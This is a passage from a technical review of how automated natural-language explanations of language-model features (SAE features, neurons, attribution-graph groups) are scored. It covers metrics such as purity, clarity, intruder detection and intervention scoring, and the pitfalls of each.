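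*Faithfulness* concerns the network's output. Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by a range of factors *m*, let the network continue random texts, and record the share of continuations *R*<sub>m</sub> that express the concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\left(\max_m R_m - R_0,\; 0\right)}{1 - R_0}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the share when the activation is zero. A faithfulness of 1 means that some factor put the concept into every continuation.

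Suppose a feature fires on Korean text and on HTTP requests, and its explanation is "Korean text". Among 100 rated texts, the feature fires on five Korean texts and five HTTP requests, and none of the other 90 is Korean. If Korean texts and HTTP requests alternate when the texts are ranked by activation, starting with an HTTP request, responsiveness is 0.94 but purity is only 0.50. Clarity would be close to 1, since almost any new Korean text would activate the feature.

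Puri and colleagues link several such patterns to particular faults.

| Low scores | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A feature for "under someone's belt" has the explanation "belt" | The explanation is imprecise |
| Clarity and purity | A feature fires on "each" and on many unrelated words | The feature is mixed |
| Purity | An explanation names the main concept of a feature that has several | The feature is mixed |
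| Responsiveness and purity | An explanation is far too broad | The explanation is too broad |

The explanation "belt" is also too broad, but responsiveness stays high because the sample probably contains few mentions of belts outside the idiom, a familiar weakness of random negatives. Clarity falls because the language model writes about ordinary belts.

Purity is harder to interpret. If a feature fires on all pets and its explanation is "dogs", purity could also be 0.50, even though the feature represents a single concept. Low purity shows that an explanation misses some strongly activating texts, but someone still has to check whether the missed texts have anything in common with the ones it covers.

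On Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 compared with 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 compared with 0.67). Many SAE features showed the "belt" pattern, with low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. When the SAE grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. The features in the larger SAE therefore seem harder to describe precisely, but not much more mixed.

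High simulation scores did not rule out mixed features. Puri and colleagues took the explanations that Choi and colleagues had released for Llama 3.1 8B neurons and selected the top 10% by simulation score. These explanations had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average explanation, but lower purity.

### Better explanations of the same features

If a new explanation of the same feature scores much higher, the old explanation was at fault. Puri and colleagues tried six explainers on SAE features. Average clarity rose from 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o, and average purity rose from 0.35 to 0.73. A low purity score can therefore come from a weak explainer as well as from a polysemantic feature.

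GPT-4o mini already reached 0.58 and 0.70, so the gains from better models were levelling off. The remaining failures may come from the features. They may also come from the evidence, since every explainer in the comparison worked from a fixed set of activating texts.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the explainer collect more evidence. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest activating texts and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. It then writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the feature's real activation on that text determines the next step:

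| Result of the test | Next step |
|---|---|
| Strong activation, as predicted | Accept the hypothesis |
| Partial match | Rewrite the hypothesis and test it again |
| Clear contradiction | Keep the hypothesis but try a different text |
| Repeated failure | Reject the hypothesis |

The final explanation combines the accepted hypotheses. For example, Neuronpedia explained a feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". Test texts with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so the revised explanation was the ending of "can't". The original explanation was too broad, but the feature itself was fairly clean.

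Han and colleagues compared their explanations with Neuronpedia's for 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets from the same activating texts. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from an explanation that activate the feature to at least half the maximum seen in the feature's ten examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, it was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.59 for theirs. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on held-out texts, was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's and 0.71 for theirs.

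The rise in generative accuracy suggests that many of Neuronpedia's failures were due to the explanation, not the feature. But the procedure selects hypotheses by whether texts written from them activate the feature, which is close to what generative accuracy measures, so the smaller rise in predictive accuracy is probably a better guide to how much the explanations improved. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy was still only 0.28 after testing. Some of those features may fire unreliably, or GPT-5 may never have proposed the right pattern.

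If tests support two hypotheses that don't overlap, the final explanation lists both, much as Ma and colleagues' structured explanations list separate components. Han and colleagues treat such features as polysemantic but do not count them. In one doubtful example, a feature fires on "terrestrial" and, weakly, on "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list of habitats. The response to "aquatic" looks like a side effect of the response to "terrestrial", not a separate meaning.

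### Describing groups of texts separately

The ten texts that activate a feature most may all show only one of its concepts. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues instead rank 512-token texts by the feature's mean activation and sample 1,000 evenly from the top 1%. They turn each text into a vector with a sentence encoder and sort the vectors into five groups with *k*-means. They then give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 texts with the highest activation in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and have it describe what the texts share.

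Kopf and colleagues give every feature five descriptions, regardless of how many meanings it has. They measure how mixed a feature is by embedding its descriptions and averaging the cosine similarity between them. A low average suggests a polysemantic feature. For one Gemma SAE feature, all five descriptions mention time and differ only in context, so the average is high.

Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL gave a different result. Earlier work had called it "possibly monosemantic", but the five groups of texts led to descriptions of quite different concepts.

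The method could also find several meanings where there is only one. Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" in texts about traffic, sport and medicine. An encoder that mainly captures topic would put these texts in separate groups. Marking the active tokens should help Gemini identify the shared word, but if Gemini describes the topics instead, the feature will look polysemantic.

To check whether the descriptions predict activation, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description, then compared the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The table gives the average AUROC.

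| Features | Best other method | Average of the five descriptions | Best of the five descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the best of five attempts tends to score higher than a single attempt. With only ten texts per description, the AUROC of a useless description would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of five independent useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The result for GPT-2 XL is far above that level, the result for Llama is somewhat above it, and the results for SAE features are below it. The published formula counts ties as failures, which may have lowered the SAE scores.

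Five different descriptions are good evidence that a feature has five meanings only if texts that fit each description activate the feature. In these results, that often seems to be true of at least one description of a GPT-2 XL neuron, but there is little evidence that the descriptions of the SAE features fit at all.

In a small study, seven people described the same groups of texts for eight features and rated how similar the descriptions were. Their ratings largely agreed with the automatic measure. For one mixed GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the automatic one 0.38. The agreement supports the similarity measure, but the participants started from groups the clustering had already made.

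### Testing a feature without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove the explainer. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

In intruder detection, an evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature, called the intruder. The other four activate it, all in the same decile of its activation range. The intruder activates some other feature. The active tokens are marked in the four activating passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

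Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top of the activation range. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. In a separate comparison of methods, an unnamed language model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with human scores. On 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. The agreement is good, but the raters were the researchers who designed the test, and each of those 40 features had only three to five trials.

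Comparing the test result with the explanation's score can help show whether the explanation or the feature is at fault. If an evaluator finds the intruder 90% of the time but the explanation scores 0.55 in detection, the texts have a recognisable pattern that the explanation doesn't convey. If the evaluator finds the intruder only 25% of the time, a better explainer is unlikely to help much.

A high intruder score doesn't rule out a mixed feature, though. Suppose a feature fires equally often on Korean text and HTTP requests. If the four activating passages include two of each, the intruder is the only passage that doesn't match another, and an ideal evaluator finds it. If three are of one kind and one is of the other, two passages look out of place, and the evaluator has to guess between them. The expected accuracy over all possible draws is 75%. A neuron that fires equally often on four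 unrelated concepts would still score about 46%.

The intruders are also easy to spot because, like the random pairs in Anthropic's sort eval, they come from arbitrary other features, not similar ones. The random marks may make them even easier to spot, because the marks can fall on words that no feature would plausibly activate on.

Paulo and Belrose object that explanations add arbitrary choices to an evaluation, such as how to prompt the explainer. But in their data, fuzzing scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.77, about as well as the language model's intruder scores did. Detection scores correlated at only 0.48. Dropping the explanation helps find the source of a low score, but it didn't clearly rank features better than fuzzing did.

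The 2025 preprint *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also tested a version that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model measures whether activating texts lie close together. The results had a correlation of 0.48 with human scores. This rose to 0.78 with a different model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

### Strong and weak activations

An explanation may also fail because a feature's weak activations have little in common with its strong ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by showing an evaluator five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one decile of activation strength and one, the intruder, from another. If the feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, the evaluator could only guess which passage was the intruder.

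Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when the four other passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. It found the intruder only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, when the four came from low deciles and the intruder from a high one. A strongly activating passage is probably the clearest example of the pattern, so it looks least like an intruder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. They also found no clear evidence of features that measure the degree of a single quality, because such features would have produced more symmetrical results.

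In Zhang and Wang's DAME test, which also covers the whole range, a judge ranks a weak, a medium and a strong activation using only the explanation. The judge ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, those that contribute most to an SAE's total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The difference is small but appeared in 65% of SAEs. It was largest, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points, for two SAE types that keep only a fixed number of top activations. It was not significant for two others, Gated and JumpReLU, perhaps because too many features fired at once in the SAEs tested.

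This could be the fault of the explanations, since a feature that fires in many contexts is harder to summarise. Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations, compared features that fired equally often, and swapped explainers and judges, but on average the deficit remained. They also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, where they could check the features without a language model. Dominant features were less likely to fire only within a single concept, so at least part of the fault lies in the features. However, JumpReLU had the largest deficit on synthetic data but none on real models.

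The difference matters more than its size suggests because dominant features have so much influence. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input, so researchers who trace what a model is doing will encounter them often.

### When careful explanations score worse

The judge can also cause a low score. In a forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne first examined explanations that Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, had produced for 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE. They considered 19 of them inadequate. Seven had the wrong breadth or missed weaker patterns, seven described the input when the feature's effect on the next token explained it better, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

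They then built an agent that could test hypotheses, inspect weak activations and change a feature's activation to see how the model's output changed. For 27 features, they compared the agent's explanations with Delphi's and with those by human interpretability researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and also judged all three sets.

| Source of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
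|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human figure is for detection alone and the other two average all three scores.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that feature quality sets a ceiling on the scores. The human scores don't support this well. If all three methods had reached a ceiling, they should have scored about the same, but the humans were far behind. Even on features with one dominant token, which should be the easiest to explain, the humans averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both automated methods, so neither had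 reached a ceiling.

The judge seems to be a large part of the problem. One human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% in detection. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human explanation covers every text that Delphi's does, so a competent judge should have given it nearly the same score, unless the test included many texts that contain the other two phrases but don't activate the feature. On embedding scores, which do not depend on Claude's answers, the human explanations were only 1.6 percentage points behind Delphi's.

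The ceiling argument is stronger for features whose activation is spread over many tokens. The best score from any of the three sources averaged 76.7% for the most diffuse features, compared with 91.6% for those with one dominant token. But each group had only five features, and longer qualifications may also confuse the judge more.

Detection is the wrong test for some features. One human explanation, that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. The agent had tools for finding such effects but rarely used them, because doing so didn't raise its score.

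### Random networks and partly random SAEs

The opposite error is a high score for a feature that reflects nothing the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing from text, yet automated explanations of their SAE features scored about as well as those of features from trained networks.

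The explanations in such a test can still be correct. A random transformer gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "the", and "the word *the*" would describe it correctly. The feature then reflects a regularity in the text that the network only passes on. The scores therefore can't show whether a network has learned the concept in an explanation, even if trained networks have more abstract features and the scores don't reflect the difference.

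Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They tested three versions:

| Version | Random part | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting decoder directions | The encoder, and the decoder directions within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their starting values |
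| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | Firing thresholds and the decoder |

For SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, the partly random versions scored 0.87 in automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, though these figures come from a single training run. The two kinds of SAE also had close scores for explained variance, a measure of reconstruction (0.79 and 0.85), predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 and 0.72), and making targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on such metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

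However, "partly random" directions can still change substantially during training. The main figures appear to be for the soft-frozen decoder, since its reported loss of reconstruction quality matches them. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting position. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, far higher than a random direction would typically have in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

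Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of explanations. Detection and fuzzing depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Two of the three versions train the encoder freely, so a large drop in their scores would be surprising. The frozen encoder is a more demanding control, because each feature's firing depends on a random direction and only its threshold can adapt. Korznikov and colleagues report that this version also stays competitive. But the SAEs with random weights that Paulo and colleagues tested scored close to chance in fuzzing, so the trained thresholds or differences in scoring may matter a great deal.

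Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 concepts, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. One of them matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

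Failure can therefore be avoided, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has been. We can't tell whether the unmatched features would have had good explanations, because synthetic vectors have no accompanying texts on which to base an explanation.

"Fires on definite articles" can be true of a feature even in a random network, so none of these controls shows that a particular explanation is false. They cast doubt on the further claim that the trained network has a unit for definite articles. To support that claim, researchers would need to compare the feature with control features that fire about as often. Suppose 60% of features in a trained SAE score above 0.9, and 50% of those in a control SAE do. A score above 0.9 would then multiply the odds that a feature came from the trained SAE by only 1.2. An explanation that covers cases a control feature could hardly track, such as the same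 error in several programming languages, would be much stronger evidence than a slightly higher score.

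## When is a group of features the right thing to explain?

An explanation that is too broad for each of several features can be right for the group. In the coffee corpus, "coffee" has a precision of 0.6 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B. If we treat the pair as one unit that fires whenever either feature does, it fires on 80 of the 100 coffee texts, and precision rises to 0.8. Grouping the eleven San Francisco features in the same way raises the precision of "San Francisco" from 0.09 to 1.0.

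This doesn't yet show that the group is a real unit. Adding a feature to a group can only add texts on which the group fires, so the precision of a fixed explanation never falls, even if the new feature is unrelated to the others. Justifying an explanation of the group requires evidence about the network itself.

### Concepts that occupy a plane

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a network represents in several dimensions. They call such a concept irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into lower-dimensional parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a place's representation, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together.

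Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured two quantities for each cloud of points **f** in a plane. The separability index *S* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of points that lie in a thin band around any line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\ \Pr\left(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

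They set *ε* to 0.1. An irreducible concept should have a high *S* and a low *M*.

To find candidates, they clustered the features of GPT-2 SAEs by decoder direction, rebuilt the network's activations from one cluster at a time, and computed both indices on the result. Among 1,000 clusters ranked by *S*(1 − *M*), the cluster for days of the week came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. In each cluster, the days, years or months lay in order around a circle. A different way of combining the indices moved months down to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

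The more important test was whether models use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, about the number expected from guessing. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

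They also tried the plane found by clustering SAE features in layer 8 of Mistral. The effect is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so it is negative when the model scores the new answer higher.

| Source of the circle | Effect in layer 8 | Effect in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Plane from clustered SAE features | −2.01 | −2.32 |

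This is good evidence for treating the cluster as a unit. Changing one SAE feature moves the activation along a single line, while changing Monday into Thursday requires moving it to another point in the plane. However, averaging out everything else only shows that the circle is enough to set the answer. The unmodified model may also rely on other information. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such concepts are rare or their method misses them.

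### Positions on the circle

If every point on the circle had a meaning, the best explanation of the cluster might be "time of the week". Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude that the days-of-the-week circle in Llama 3.1 8B holds seven separate states. When they moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while moves of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation shifted towards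 the centre of the circle along the spoke for one of the days, rather than along the arc between them.

If the days were seven exact points, they would strictly count as a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, because a line through any two of them would contain two-sevenths of the activations, assuming the days are equally common. They would still score as fairly irreducible on the softer index. Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the circle, and they caution that weekdays are discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. On their account, "days of the week" correctly describes the plane, and "Tuesday" describes one position in it.

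Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a similar arrangement for temperature. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of a curved structure, and another labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other end. Each label is accurate for its own region, but neither indicates that the two features belong to the same scale. Goodfire recovers such structures by clustering features by their firing patterns.

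### Changing the size of the dictionary

A second reason to look beyond single features is that the list of features depends on the size of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, which it calls stitching. The researchers inserted each feature from a 1,536-feature SAE into a 768-feature one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice.

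The maximum cosine similarity between the inserted feature's decoder direction and those of the smaller SAE roughly predicted whether the error would fall, which it usually did when the similarity was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features were new, including one for "make sure" with no close counterpart. The others mostly replaced features of the smaller SAE, sometimes one for one and sometimes in groups that had to be swapped together.

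Some features in larger SAEs each resembled several features in smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so two fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, although "blue square" is a combination of two simpler concepts.

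To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features for 49,152 GPT-2 features, with about four active for each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o mini the explanations of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature's own explanation from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, while guessing would give 20%.

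A shared explanation can therefore be correct because it names a shared component. "Scientists" would be too broad for the Einstein feature, but it may correctly describe what this feature shares with the features for other scientists. The 73% is less impressive than it looks because the other four explanations belonged to random features, which the label "scientists" alone would often rule out. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance may be a failure of the meta-SAE, but some may be what distinguishes each feature from related features.

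### Training the same SAE again

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features if they start from different random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations to measure how often this happens. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

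The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but they spanned a similar space across runs. The main directions of that space in one run accurately approximated the unstable features of other runs. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run did nearly as well on the others.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true concepts, 80 had directions spread over the whole space and 20 had directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. In such a case, an explanation of one feature partly describes the chance outcome of a training run, while an explanation of the plane would not.

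It's much less clear that the unstable GPT-2 features form groups that anyone could explain. Each SAE has about 1,600 of them, and they effectively span 59% to 65% of the model's dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 if the model is the smallest GPT-2, which has 768. No short phrase could describe so large a space. A random 480-dimensional space would also capture about 62% of the variance of evenly spread directions, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. The unstable features may divide into many small, reproducible groups, but the overall comparison doesn't show the boundaries between them.

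Most features don't need to be explained as a group. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) matched features between runs and reached an average correlation of about 0.80 with suitable SAE designs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little harm in their GPT-2 experiments, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Instability is therefore only a weak reason to give up on single features in general, though it is a good reason to doubt some single-feature explanations.

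### Groups in attribution graphs

Researchers also group features to make attribution graphs easier to read. An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a network's feed-forward layers. Even after they removed the less influential parts, a graph often had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. They drew similar features as a single box, often called a supernode, with arrows for the group's combined effects.

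For example, Ameisen and colleagues' model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has a group of features for each word. These groups feed others that promote each word's first letter, which feed a group for "say DAG". To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations along feature directions, and the effects mostly matched the graphs' predictions. This supports the connections drawn between groups, but agreement about a group's total effect doesn't show that its members are interchangeable.

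People usually form these groups by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model form them from the features' descriptions, then scores each group with a version of detection. A judge reads the group's description and ten texts, and picks the five that activate a feature in the group. The other five come from ungrouped features in the same graph. On 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better. On 100 prompts about capital cities that required an intermediate step, the method found a group for that step in 97.

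The score can't show whether the features belong together. A model that groups features by their descriptions will put two features together if both are described as "coffee", even when that description is too broad for each. Grouping them then makes the description look better, as it did with the union of A and B. A stricter control would replace one member with a similar feature from outside the group. If the score stayed the same, the description would not explain why the group includes one feature and excludes the other.

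### What a group's label leaves out

A correct group label can still lead to wrong predictions about the group's members. "Temperature" fits both of Goodfire's features, but someone who used the cold-weather feature to detect heatwaves would find almost none. "Determiners" likewise fits the article and possessive features, which hardly ever fire together.

A group's label can also hide opposite effects among its members. *ADAG* (2026) describes each group in an attribution graph using two averages over its members, one of how much each input token contributes to them and one of how much they contribute to the output. Suppose one member raises the score of "is" by 2 and lowers that of "are" by 2, while another does the reverse. Both might fire on the subject of a sentence, so the input average would look clear. But their average contribution to each verb would be zero, and a reader would wrongly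 conclude that the group has no effect on the choice of verb.

One remedy is to report how much the members vary along with their average. If every member fires on similar texts and has a similar effect, the group label loses little information. If they differ, a reader needs a label that describes both the group and its members, such as "temperature, with separate features for cold and heat".

### Explaining features by their effects

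If firing patterns don't settle whether features belong together, the features' effects on the output might. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) found that descriptions based on activating texts often fail to capture what a feature does to the output, and proposes two alternatives. One amplifies the feature and lists the tokens that become more likely. The other, which needs no texts, multiplies the feature's direction **d** by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns activations into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest results.

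These output-based descriptions captured effects better than input-based ones, but combining the two did best on both kinds of test. Output tokens can also be misleading. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps only tokens whose scores are extreme outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2, and still warns that these may be noise.

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, tests an explanation of a feature's effect. The network continues some texts normally and others with the feature amplified. A judge reads each continuation and computes how probable the explanation *z* is after it. If *g*<sub>f</sub> is a continuation with the feature amplified and *g*<sub>0</sub> a normal one, the score is

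$$S(z,f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid g_f)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid g_0)\right]$$

As an invented example, suppose the explanation "promotes words about coffee" has an average log-probability of −12 after normal continuations and −9 after amplified ones. The score is the difference, 3, so amplifying the feature made the explanation about 20 times as probable. An explanation about legal clauses might stay at −15 and score 0. Stronger amplification usually makes an effect more obvious, so comparing features fairly requires interventions of similar strength.

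### Why the same effect doesn't identify a feature

Amplifying a feature by a fixed amount *c* changes the activation vector from **x** to **x** + *c***d**, where **d** is the feature's decoder direction. Everything the network computes afterwards depends on this new vector. If two features in the same layer have the same decoder direction, amplifying either one by *c* produces the same vector, and therefore the same continuations and the same score for every explanation. The score contains no information about when either feature normally fires. Different directions can also give the same result if the difference between them doesn't affect later layers.

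Intervention scoring therefore can't separate features that have the same effect but fire on different texts, as the article and possessive features nearly do. Detection fails instead on features that fire on the same texts but have different effects.

Switching a feature off works differently, because it removes *f*(**x**)**d**, which is zero wherever the feature doesn't fire. If only one of two features fires on a text, only switching off that one can change the output. But this difference comes from the firing pattern, which evaluators could have measured without intervening.

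Looking at firing and effects together gives a more useful answer.

| | Same effect | Different effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire on the same texts** | One explanation for the group is enough | Shared description of the texts, separate descriptions of the effects |
| **Fire on different texts** | Shared description of the effect, separate descriptions of the texts | Separate explanations, perhaps with a note on a common topic |

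A group explanation loses nothing only when the features match exactly, which real features rarely do. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much difference matters for their purpose. For example, someone who wants to change a model's output can ignore a difference in firing that would make a detector unreliable.

### Intervening on the whole group

Changing several features together can reveal effects that changing one alone does not. Suppose a model writes a plural verb whenever its total plural signal is at least 1. Three features, P1, P2 and P3, each add 1 to the signal. Someone has mistakenly grouped them with Q, a coffee feature.

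| Features switched off | Plural signal left | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | plural |
| P1, P2, P3 and Q | 0 | singular |
| P2, P3 and Q | 1 | plural |
| P1, P2 and P3 | 0 | singular |

Switching off P1 alone suggests that it does nothing. Switching off the whole group shows that the group matters, but not that every member does. In the last two rows, leaving P1 on preserves the plural verb, while leaving Q on doesn't, so Q doesn't belong. P2 and P3 would give the same result as P1, and no test of this effect could distinguish the three. A group explanation is appropriate for that effect, even if the features fire on different nouns elsewhere. Such redundancy may also help explain why Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

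A large group of features may have an effect simply because it is large. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this when it suppresses the features labelled for one entity and amplifies those for another. One control uses random features from outside the concept groups, with the same number in each layer as the labelled group. Another uses the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the labelled group's total influence. If the labelled group changes the answer and neither control does, the concept explains the result better than the number or influence of the features.

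A successful group intervention can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the direction that researchers changed combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. Changing the combined direction carried the concept's signal into the second part, so the answer changed through a route the model had not been using. Groups span more directions than single features, which allows more such combinations. Copying the group's activations from a real text about another concept, instead of choosing values freely, makes an unnatural combination less likely, but can't rule one out if only part of the activation is copied.
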